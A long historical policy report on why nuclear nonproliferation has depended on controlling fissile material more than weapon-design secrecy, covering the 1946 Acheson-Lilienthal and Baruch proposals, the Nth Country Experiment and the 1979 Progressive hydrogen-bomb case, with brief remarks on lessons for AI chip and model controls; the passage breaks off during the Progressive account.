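# Why nuclear security relies on controlling material rather than keeping weapon designs secret, and what carries over to AI

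## What a nuclear weapon requires, and the choice made in 1946

A nuclear weapon is a bomb that draws its energy from the nuclei of atoms instead of from a chemical reaction. The United States built and used the first ones in 1945. Eight more states have them today: Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

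Governments use two kinds of control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Knowledge controls restrict information through classification, secrecy laws and bans on publication. Material controls limit, count, guard or remove the physical inputs to a weapon, including the equipment that makes them. The usual view is that material controls are mainly responsible for limiting the spread, because spies, outside physicists and journalists have all obtained weapon design information, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons.

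Whether that account is right now also matters for artificial intelligence. Governments restrict sales of the chips used to train AI models, but research methods circulate in papers and by word of mouth, and anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file. Applying the nuclear precedent to chips, methods or models requires knowing what limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Fission and the two routes to fissile material

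A nuclear bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus into two lighter ones, the split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If, on average, more than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction grows, and in enough of the right material it grows fast enough to explode. In this report, fissile material means material that can sustain a nuclear explosion, which in practice is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

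Neither material can be mined. Uranium ore is fairly common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235. Almost all the rest is U-238, a slightly heavier form (isotope) of the same element, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of U-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass and repeat the process many times. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) once the U-235 share reaches 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%.

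The other route uses U-238. Inside a reactor, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate it from the used fuel, which is simpler in principle than sorting isotopes. But the fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding. A state that takes this route needs a reactor, uranium to fuel it and a separation plant.

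The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, pursued both routes at once, and its spending roughly shows where the effort went. The figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Site | Main task | Spending to end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making and separating plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
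| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 4% |

Most of the rest went to other research, special materials and overhead. The government spent about 21 dollars at the two production sites for every dollar it spent at Los Alamos.

The ratio may overstate how much harder it is to make the material than to design the weapon. The army built two very large enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, using different methods, at roughly half a billion dollars each, because nobody knew in advance which would work. A later builder who did know could skip one of them. Los Alamos was also cheap because it had an extraordinary group of physicists, whose contribution isn't reflected in the spending. Still, the accounts show that for the first builder, working in haste, making the material was by far the larger industrial task.

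### Why material is easier to control than information

Someone can copy a document without removing the original, so its owner may never find out. The copy is as good as the original, and anyone who has it can make more. Nobody can recall the contents once they have spread, and a leak in one country exposes the secret however well other countries guard it. Another laboratory may also reach the same result independently.

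Fissile material differs in each of these respects. There is a finite amount of it, all of it was produced at some plant, and someone always has custody of it. If a thief takes a kilogram, the owner has a kilogram less, and a careful stocktaking can reveal the loss. The owner can recover stolen material, or can make material unusable in weapons by diluting the uranium or burning the material in a reactor.

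That makes it possible to base controls on something like bookkeeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, does this through safeguards, which use accounting and inspection to detect whether states have diverted nuclear material. Inspectors compare a government's records with their own measurements. Their accounting unit is the significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kg of plutonium. Safeguards do not stop theft, so each state also provides its own physical protection, meaning guards, barriers and procedures. Physical protection drew far more attention once people began to worry about theft by terrorists.

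The contrast between material and knowledge is not absolute. In a plant that handles tonnes of material, even a small percentage error in measurement can leave a good deal unaccounted for. Some knowledge is also hard to copy, because documents don't fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and personal contact.

Secrecy has also sometimes worked. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how physicists in the United States began withholding their own papers on fission in 1940, before the government asked them to. One of the papers reported that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists tested graphite too, but got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, a scarce substitute they never had enough of. Another withheld paper, by the Princeton physicist Louis Turner, pointed towards plutonium.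 Quist thinks the German effort might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read the American results.

This is about the best case there is for controlling knowledge, but it depended on a small circle of authors, cooperative journal editors and a German mistake. Both papers dealt with ways of making fissile material, and neither described a weapon.

### What the government published in 1945

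On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released its own account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), soon known as the Smyth Report. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report included the development of Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction.

The official purpose of publication was to inform citizens, who Henry Smyth, a physicist and consultant to the project, believed could not take responsibility for nuclear policy unless they knew something about it. According to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, went through the text with the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence and others to keep out anything that would help a bomb builder. Smyth warned readers in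 the preface that secrecy had shaped both the detail and the emphasis. The title first intended, "Atomic Bombs", was also dropped for secrecy. Smyth later recalled that President Harry Truman made the final decision to release the report.

In a joint declaration of November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders called atomic bombs weapons in which "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly". Many people disagreed, arguing that other countries could not match the accumulated experience behind the bomb or the industry needed to build it. Scientists answered that competent people everywhere already knew the main findings of the underlying physics, and that every country was trying to build the same industry anyway.

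Few of them wanted to publish everything. In December 1945 a committee of seven scientists, including the wartime heads of the project's major laboratories, recommended releasing a large body of basic science promptly and more of it later. The committee wanted to withhold information that bore directly on making weapons or running the production plants as long as there was no effective international control.

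### The case for international ownership

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American position on international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the study to five consultants: Oppenheimer, three senior company executives, and David Lilienthal, the chairman, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. They spent seven weeks on it and toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It is still one of the fullest arguments for controlling material rather than knowledge.

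The consultants began with uranium. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if anyone could get atomic energy out of clay or iron. But every route to the bomb they could foresee required uranium. Thorium, the only other candidate, could yield explosive material only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. High concentrations of either element occur only under special geological conditions. These physical facts limited what had to be controlled. The consultants expected steady scientific progress but thought uranium would remain necessary.

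Peaceful and military nuclear programmes have most of their steps in common. Both need mines, refineries and reactors, and may need enrichment. A treaty that banned only bombs would let every country build everything short of one, and other countries would have only its promise to stop there.

The consultants unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail, though they had started out expecting to recommend it. By one estimate, a single diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. Inspectors with only police duties would fall behind the technology, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Good engineers would not want the job. Above all, states that ran their own plants would remain rivals, and suspicion of the others would give each a motive for secret work.

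The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation whatever it planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions. The consultants thought it would be far easier to detect a banned activity than to prove that a lawful one was being misused.

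This required separating dangerous work from safe work. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of a bomb maker's three main problems: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making that into a weapon. Countries could keep the rest, including medical and scientific uses of radioactive substances, small research reactors and, under light supervision, some power reactors. The power reactors were to run on "denatured" fuel, fissile material treated so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a state with enough skill could undo the treatment, and within three months the American negotiator told the United Nations that the public had overrated it.

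They also planned for the possibility that the arrangement would collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its own soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would also give other countries an unmistakable warning.

The scheme still restricted knowledge in one way, by letting only the Authority do research on atomic explosives. Otherwise the consultants expected secrecy to end. They attributed the American monopoly to knowledge and physical facilities, and thought the United States could hand over the facilities on a schedule, but that the knowledge would spread whatever anyone did. They wrote that if the plan broke down halfway, America's favourable position "will depend upon material things".

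Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that the first round of disclosures of secret information might save as much as a year for a country that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself within five years. The consultants would not commit to a number. They thought the theoretical secrets might save a rival a year or so, or very little time, and that even with all the theory it would still face a major programme "surely lasting many years".

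The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Joseph Stalin ordered a crash programme. Its scientists had the Smyth Report and, from spies inside the Manhattan Project, a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. They still needed four years, which fits the view that most of the time goes into building plants and producing material. But the American lead was shorter than the five to twenty years the consultants had expected. Either the stolen information or Soviet industry helped more than the consultants had assumed, and we can't tell which from a single case.

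### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the international authority and its ownership of dangerous plants. It mainly added swift and certain penalties for violators, which no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape. Baruch justified the speed by estimating that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret.

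The consultants had left enforcement out to avoid terms that implied mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The veto was essential to Moscow because most members of the General Assembly leaned towards Washington.

The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once an adequate control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons immediately and adding measures to enforce the ban afterwards. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position over the next six months.

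Controls on material alone do not put countries on an equal footing if one of them already has the skills to make a bomb, and this imbalance was part of the quarrel over the plan. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. His charge had some basis, because the consultants had assured their American readers that early disclosures would not give any other country the experience and know-how on which much of the US lead rested. The Soviet Union would have given up the right to build its own plants while the only people who had ever made a bomb were on the other side.

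Better terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cites documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. Holloway does not conclude from this that Stalin wanted a deal or thought one possible, since the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb had been under way for more than a year. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

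On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was dead in practice because the Soviet Union would have vetoed it in the Security Council, although the commission continued until 1952, as the essay *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* notes. The plan's failure provides little evidence about whether international ownership would have kept uranium and plutonium out of national weapons programmes, because no government ever tried it.

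### The law Congress passed

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) became law on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech and before the diplomats had finished negotiating. It restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power. This became Restricted Data unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries, even on industrial uses, until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

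Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist explains that legislators found that line hard to draw. News of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, and the final version of the bill restricted almost all information in the field.

Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information in two ways. It is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without an official having to classify it, which is why people call it "born secret". It also covers information that the government neither produced nor owns, so a private citizen working alone can create a state secret. The government tested that power in court in 1979, in a case against a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb.

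The Act controlled material as well as information. It made the commission the owner of all fissile material in the United States and of every plant able to produce a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. Researchers could borrow material, but only in amounts too small for a weapon. Congress thus adopted domestically much of what the consultants had wanted for the world, with a government agency in place of the international one. It had no such authority over other countries and relied instead on keeping information from them.

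### The partial return to material controls

That policy did not last long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the UN General Assembly, a plan under which governments would share civilian nuclear technology and contribute fissile material to an international agency. The following year Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act, declared that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military applications, and opened the field to private industry. The law kept the category of Restricted Data. The definition in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) has the same three parts as in 1946, but it names weapon design explicitly and excludes whatever officials declassify or move to another category.

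The IAEA opened in 1957. Eisenhower's bank of fissile material remained minor, and inspection became the agency's central task. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, set the present scope of inspection. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise in return to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

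This is much less than the consultants asked for. The IAEA counts material but does not own it, and a member state may enrich uranium or separate plutonium in its own plants as long as inspectors can check its records. Barnard and colleagues had unanimously judged this combination of national ownership and inspection inadequate. Atoms for Peace also worked against secrecy by sending reactors, training and technical papers to dozens of countries.

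### The claim and its rival

This report tests the claim that controls on fissile material have done more than secrecy to keep the number of nuclear states small. The argument is that design knowledge has spread well beyond the nine states that have nuclear weapons, while fissile material has remained hard to make, hard to hide and possible to count. As early as the 1960s, young physicists in an American government experiment produced a workable weapon design from open literature. The National Security Archive takes roughly this view when it calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation, though it adds that design information still deserves special protection.

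A rival explanation is that few states wanted the bomb. A weapons programme is expensive and risks provoking sanctions or attack. Many countries that could afford one live under American protection, and others came to regard the weapon as illegitimate or useless to them. A shortage of material does not explain the decisions of Japan, Sweden or South Africa. Japan enriches uranium and separates plutonium under safeguards but has built no bomb, Sweden did serious weapons research and gave it up, and South Africa dismantled the several bombs it had made.

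The two explanations are hard to separate by counting countries, because they interact. Scarce material makes a bomb harder to build, and a government that only mildly wants one may give up even though it could have succeeded. Cases where somebody clearly wanted a weapon, or a weapon design, are more informative, because one can look at what slowed them down. The claim would be in doubt if such people had the material but stalled for lack of a design or practical skill, or if production turned out to be easy once they had the right drawings. The second possibility is the more difficult one for the claim, because instructions for making fissile material are themselves information. The consultants anticipated some of this in 1946. They wrote that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, and that quite probably this would always be so, "but it is not a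 law of nature".

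## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967

In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts worried about the "fourth country" problem, the question of which state would follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in acquiring nuclear weapons. France settled the question with its first test in early 1960. According to the National Security Archive, analysts then began to write about an "Nth country" problem, since they could not say how many more states would follow. They expected new nuclear states to make the world less stable and to reduce American influence.

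The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, named eight countries besides France that could afford to develop nuclear weapons and delivery systems within ten years. The analysts believed that only China had started a weapons programme, though they expected Israel to try. They also estimated how long each country would take to test its first device if it decided in the next year or so to build one.

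| Country | Estimated time from decision to first test |
|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years |
| Israel, Sweden | 2–3 years |
| West Germany, India | 4–5 years |
| Italy, Japan | 5–6 years |
| China | Already under way; test possible as early as 1964 |

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and Israel and India acquired nuclear weapons later. The other five never did, including Canada, which could have done so fastest. This supports the rival explanation that few states wanted the bomb. The analysts expected political determination and strategic aims to matter more than differences in wealth and technical skill.

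They also thought the technical obstacles were shrinking. Natural uranium had become easier to obtain, and countries without nuclear weapons had more than a hundred reactors running or under construction, most of them small research reactors. It was less clear how much the secrecy of weapon designs still hindered a country trying to build its first weapon.

### The rules of the experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified literature. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) explains that a country seeking a small stockpile faces two major technical problems: making the fissile material and designing the weapon. The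 experiment dealt only with the second. James Frank, who edited the report, was a Livermore weapon designer and coordinated the technical correspondence.

The Livermore laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two young physicists on short research appointments there, who agreed to work on the project half-time. Robert Selden, an Army research associate, joined them full-time in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, in fields far from weapons. Dobson had worked in atomic physics, Pipkorn on solids and Selden on liquid helium. Before his job interview, Selden had tried to recall all the nuclear physics he knew, and he found it very strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

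The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes the three as having "no nuclear knowledge", which is a little too strong. Selden had taken a one-semester course in experimental nuclear physics from a Los Alamos veteran, and Dobson knew in outline that there were two ways to set off a fission bomb. But neither had seriously thought about how to design one.

The operating rules called for an explosive with "a militarily significant yield" but set no figure for the yield, which is the energy an explosion releases. The designers were to imagine that they worked for a small nation and that a few such weapons would noticeably affect its foreign relations. They could use any unclassified source, as long as they recorded it.

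A committee of Livermore scientists oversaw the work and stood in for the technical staff that a real country would have. If the designers wanted an experiment or a calculation, they had to specify it in writing, and the committee sent back the result in writing. The designers could have calculations run on the laboratory's computers, but they never received the programs.

*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory banned conversation because an expert who hears a good guess may confirm it with a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression. The committee also refused to volunteer information. Frank compared the committee to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

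Under the "born secret" rule, the three needed security clearances for their own ideas and had to work inside the laboratory's fence. Working there exposed them to accidental hints, and Dobson and Selden kept a list of possible leaks. Dobson once cut off a colleague who had started to describe the most surprising thing about thermonuclear weapons. Selden left his office after hearing someone next door draw on a blackboard and say "detonation". The released incidents look minor, but officials have blacked out others.

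### Three years of part-time work

By the end of 1964 the designers had chosen plutonium over highly enriched uranium. They had also chosen implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the fissile material, over the simpler gun method, which shoots two pieces together. Their imaginary treasury had told them that the country could afford to produce only one of the two materials. They thought both would cost about the same, and preferred plutonium because making it would give the country experience with reactors. This choice ruled out the gun method, which does not work with plutonium. They also admitted that implosion appealed to them as the more sophisticated and challenging problem.

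F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, doubted that a real government would have made the same choice. They thought it would care more about quick results than about interesting physics, and was unlikely to ask its bomb designers for advice on the national economy. The designers agreed that they could have submitted a uranium gun design much sooner, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a small team could produce a design. A country that chose the gun to save time would still have had to enrich uranium, which had been the Manhattan Project's largest expense.

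Dobson and Selden spent much of their early work reading. Selden told Stober, in an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), that he went to the library, looked under one subject after another and stumbled across useful publications. Dobson said that what they found greatly reduced the number of preliminary experiments they needed. They later divided their progress into three levels of understanding, the first of which a policy study published in 1960 had already reached.

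The physicists finished a complete first design in December 1965. They then decided to do more calculations, which they expected to take a month or two but which took most of the following year. The calculations gave them a much better understanding of how the weapon would behave. They wrote that they would have submitted a design at the earlier level if they had known how long the work would take. They submitted the final design in September 1966 and a full draft of their report in December.

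The project took about three person-years, and Dobson and colleagues say that almost half of this went into the final report and other documentation. The isolation also slowed the designers down. They spent a lot of time wording their requests and puzzling over the answers, and in the first year and a half they put off some questions because they didn't want to look foolish. Frank thought they had missed the feedback that comes from explaining and defending one's work to colleagues with different specialities.

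The designers declined to compare their technical progress with that of wartime Los Alamos. Los Alamos had more people, some of the world's best physicists and the motivation of a war. But the three at Livermore knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that the big secret was "that the thing went off". No government could withhold that fact after Hiroshima, so no later programme risked spending a fortune on something impossible.

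The experiment ended on 10 April 1967 with a hypothetical test. Livermore's test group told the designers to assume that the explosion had taken place and gave them the results. The committee threw a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

The designers believed their fission weapon was credible without a real test. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, but added that further study might change their minds. They had once been just as unsure about fission. The CIA's analysts, however, thought that an untested fission weapon of original design would be of uncertain reliability, and that a country would stockpile one only under very unusual pressure.

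### Whether the design would have worked

The Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995, and the experiment became widely known in 2003, when Stober and a *Guardian* journalist published interviews with Dobson and Selden. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) draws the usual conclusion: any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon, and the real limit is access to fissile material. (The article also credits the Pentagon with launching the project, though Livermore worked for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.)

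This conclusion assumes that the design was good. The released report does not establish that, because the government removed the predicted yield, most of the technical review and Frank's own statement of the conclusions.

The historian Alex Wellerstein made this objection forcefully in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), drawing on what survives of the review by Eby and Germain. Livermore's detailed calculations, which used programs that the designers did not have, disagreed with two of the designers' numbers. The reviewers wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted", citing an "extreme sensitivity" whose explanation officials have blacked out. Wellerstein found no sign in the report that anyone except the designers expected the weapon to work as planned. American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations because they had corrected them against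 a very large number of test explosions, and the three newcomers had no comparable data. Wellerstein suspected a yield of a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb, but called this a hunch.

The review is weaker evidence against the design than it first appears. Eby and Germain disputed how well the designers could predict the yield, but a bomb that falls well short of its predicted yield can still be devastating. Part of their analysis also concerned an early version of the final design. Still, Wellerstein was right that in 2012 the documents contained no positive evidence of success.

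In January 2025 the National Security Archive published two documents that do. The first, Fulton (1967), *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, is a State Department memo from December 1967 inviting officials to hear about the experiment. It says that three physicists working part-time had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design" in about three years. Robert Fulton had attended a briefing a couple of weeks earlier and was probably repeating what he had heard there, so the memo adds little independent support.

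The second document is the 1969 report by Dobson and colleagues, which contains an edited transcript of the briefing. In the introduction, Frank told the audience that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: it had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was secret. Frank's statement is stronger evidence than Fulton's because he had played a central part in developing the Polaris missile warhead and had edited the report that contained Eby and Germain's criticisms. He also gave the briefing at Los Alamos and Livermore, where people in the audience knew enough to object. This answers Wellerstein's point that only the designers seemed to believe in the design.

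It is still unclear how large the explosion would have been. The only indication is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank took the two designers aside after their last briefing at Livermore and told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein considers that phrase nearly meaningless without units.

As recalled in the press accounts, the designers first learned how their weapon had done from Frank's remark in 1968, but the briefing transcript shows that the laboratory had given them test results in April 1967. Perhaps those were simulated measurements, and Frank was the first to tell them plainly how it had done.

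Wellerstein's hunch and Frank's remark may roughly agree, since "the same order of magnitude" could mean anything from several kilotons to several tens of kilotons. The design would probably have produced a real nuclear explosion, but its designers could not have reliably predicted the yield.

### From three physicists to a country

When someone at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore was selective in hiring physicists and stricter still with postdoctoral researchers, whom it chose for their ability to do independent research. He put the three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. That is still a large group, and a country with a serious physics faculty could probably find three physicists of that caliber, though a country with only a handful of trained physicists might not.

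The laboratory also helped more than the rules suggest. Its staff refused to give hints, but the people answering the participants' questions had designed many working weapons, so the participants had good reason to trust the answers. A real team would have to run its own experiments and would sometimes misread the results. But it could also work full-time, talk freely, hire explosives specialists and spy. Selden remarked that a real Nth country would have done a much better job of finding out what went on at Livermore.

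The designers never had to build the weapon. One operating rule was to assume that they could have any material made into any shape, which kept fabrication and procurement out of the experiment. Their design was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, according to the National Security Archive, and the weapon would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck, though not on a missile. But a team building it would also have had to cast the metal, prepare the explosives and put the parts together, and Wellerstein notes that they would have had to do this without killing themselves.

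Frank told the briefing audiences that many people after the war had imagined a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. The experiment suggests that good physicists can work out much of that understanding from books. The rules excluded testing whether they could also acquire the tacit knowledge needed to make the parts.

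The experiment's rules gave the designers as much plutonium as they wanted, so it also could not show that fissile material was the limiting factor, although Nautilus says it did. The evidence about material is in a separate cost estimate at the back of the 1967 report.

### What the plutonium would have cost

C. R. Henry, who wrote the appendix, estimated what a country would need to produce five to ten weapons of this design a year. Henry treated the plutonium plants separately from the weapons factory.

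| | Plutonium production | Weapon factory |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | A 200-megawatt reactor, with uranium and plutonium processing plants | About 10 buildings on 30–40 acres, with a separate remote site for test instruments and explosives storage |
| Output | About 50 kg of plutonium a year | 5–10 weapons a year |
| Staff | Several hundred | About 400 |
| Cost to build | About $60 million | Not in the released text |
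| Cost to run | About $10 million a year, including 100 tons of uranium | Not in the released text |

According to the appendix, plutonium production is the major expense of the weapon. Henry also expected it to limit how fast bombs could be made. The factory would usually need only one shift a day because it would not have enough plutonium for more. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, the reactor would make enough plutonium for about six bombs a year.

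The factory needed a staff of about 400, compared with three people for the design, even though Henry kept its cost down. He used the simplest buildings that would do, didn't necessarily follow American safety practice in every detail, and placed the factory inside an existing weapons plant. He also assumed that the country would buy whatever equipment, materials and components it could on the world market.

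The $60 million figure is probably too low. Henry called it a minimal estimate and based it partly on the advertised prices of complete power reactors, which excluded their fuel facilities. One of Henry's sources, a 1964 report from the government's Savannah River plutonium plant, put a 40-megawatt reactor at $30–45 million and a 400-megawatt one at $95–135 million.

The CIA's 1963 estimates were also higher, though they can't be compared directly with Henry's because they cover the whole programme, including the weapon itself. The CIA estimated that a minimum programme, producing one or two weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test and $20–30 million a year afterwards. A programme producing 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million up to the first test and $70–100 million a year afterwards. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at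 least two-thirds of it on military-related work.

Henry's figure gives no reason to think that cost alone would have stopped many governments, even if the true cost was twice as high. The appendix lists a Canadian-designed power reactor for Pakistan, then a poor country, at the same $60 million. Some of the knowledge needed to process the materials was not secret either. In another appendix, R. A. James judged that a team of chemical engineers would have no trouble designing and running a suitable plant.

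A country would still need a large reactor, a plant to separate the plutonium and a hundred tons of uranium a year. Other governments can notice these things, refuse to sell them or insist on inspecting them. This is the report's best support for material controls, but governments have to use them. The CIA's analysts warned that the plutonium route had become "a well marked trail" whose early stages looked almost the same as those of a peaceful programme.

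The experiment and the appendix both support the claim that material has mattered more than design secrets, but the experiment is stronger evidence because it was an actual trial. Capable people produced a probably workable design from public sources with about three person-years of effort. The appendix's evidence about material is an engineer's estimate on paper. Neither explains why Canada or Sweden stopped short of a bomb.

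### What officials still keep secret

After the experiment succeeded, the government still believed it had information to protect. Someone joked that the briefing should be classified "Unclassified-Restricted Data", because the result was secret even though every source was public. The Energy Department still withholds the bibliography, although anyone could once have found the listed publications in a library.

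Keeping a compilation secret can slow a rival down even if every item in it is public. The designers told their audiences that coming up with the right questions had been a major part of the problem. A new team that had their reading list and knew which calculations had turned out to matter could skip many of the detours that took up the designers' second and third years.

Keeping the design secret may not delay the bomb, however. CIA analysts estimated that India, Italy, Japan and West Germany would each need four to six years from a decision to a first test. A small team could design the weapon in that time while others built the reactor and separated the plutonium. If the design took one year instead of three, the team would still have to wait for the plutonium.

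## The hydrogen bomb article in The Progressive, 1979

The Livermore physicists had designed a fission bomb. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The United States first exploded one in 1952. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had also exploded hydrogen bombs, but the American government still treated how the weapon worked as one of its most important secrets. That year the government went to court to stop The Progressive from printing an explanation by a writer who had no security clearance.

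### How Morland put the article together

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former air force officer who had a degree in economics and had taken a few university science courses. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. In 1978 he was lecturing to activists who opposed nuclear power. Morland (2005) recalls wanting a model warhead that he could open in front of an audience, so people would see the bomb as an industrial product made of parts.

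In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret. A student from Oak Ridge gave him an answer that was partly wrong but led him to a weapons factory there. He found two different drawings of the hydrogen bomb in two encyclopedias. Then *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, hired him to write about nuclear secrecy and gave him $500 for travel. He took the unclassified tours at six of the seven factories that made parts for hydrogen bombs.

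He also interviewed five well-known experts. By his account, none of them both knew the secret and was willing to help. One was George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who for years had challenged his graduate students to work out the secret, without success. Rathjens looked at one of Morland's early drawings and said he didn't think it would work. The breakthrough came in November 1978 at Los Alamos, when a Manhattan Project veteran looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and mentioned something it left out. A month later Morland had a drawing he thought was good enough to publish.

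In a 1981 review of Morland's book about the affair, The Christian Science Monitor credited his success partly to "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists". The Livermore laboratory had banned conversation in its own experiment to prevent such slips. Morland's article therefore shows that a persistent amateur could work out most of the secret by reading and pick up the rest from people who didn't realise what they were telling him, but not that someone could have found it in a library alone.

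### Why the magazine sent it for checking

Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent drafts to outside reviewers. Four of them worked at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory that did not design weapons, and later wrote a book about the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They found serious technical errors in the draft and a couple of plausible ideas that had not occurred to them. The draft gave no sizes, proportions or exact shapes, and they judged that a country starting from it would still need a multibillion-dollar programme.

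Most of the four saw no harm in publication. George Stanford worried that the article would remove some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that mystique did not deter governments with the industry and desire to build the weapon. He thought the mystique mainly kept the American public ignorant.

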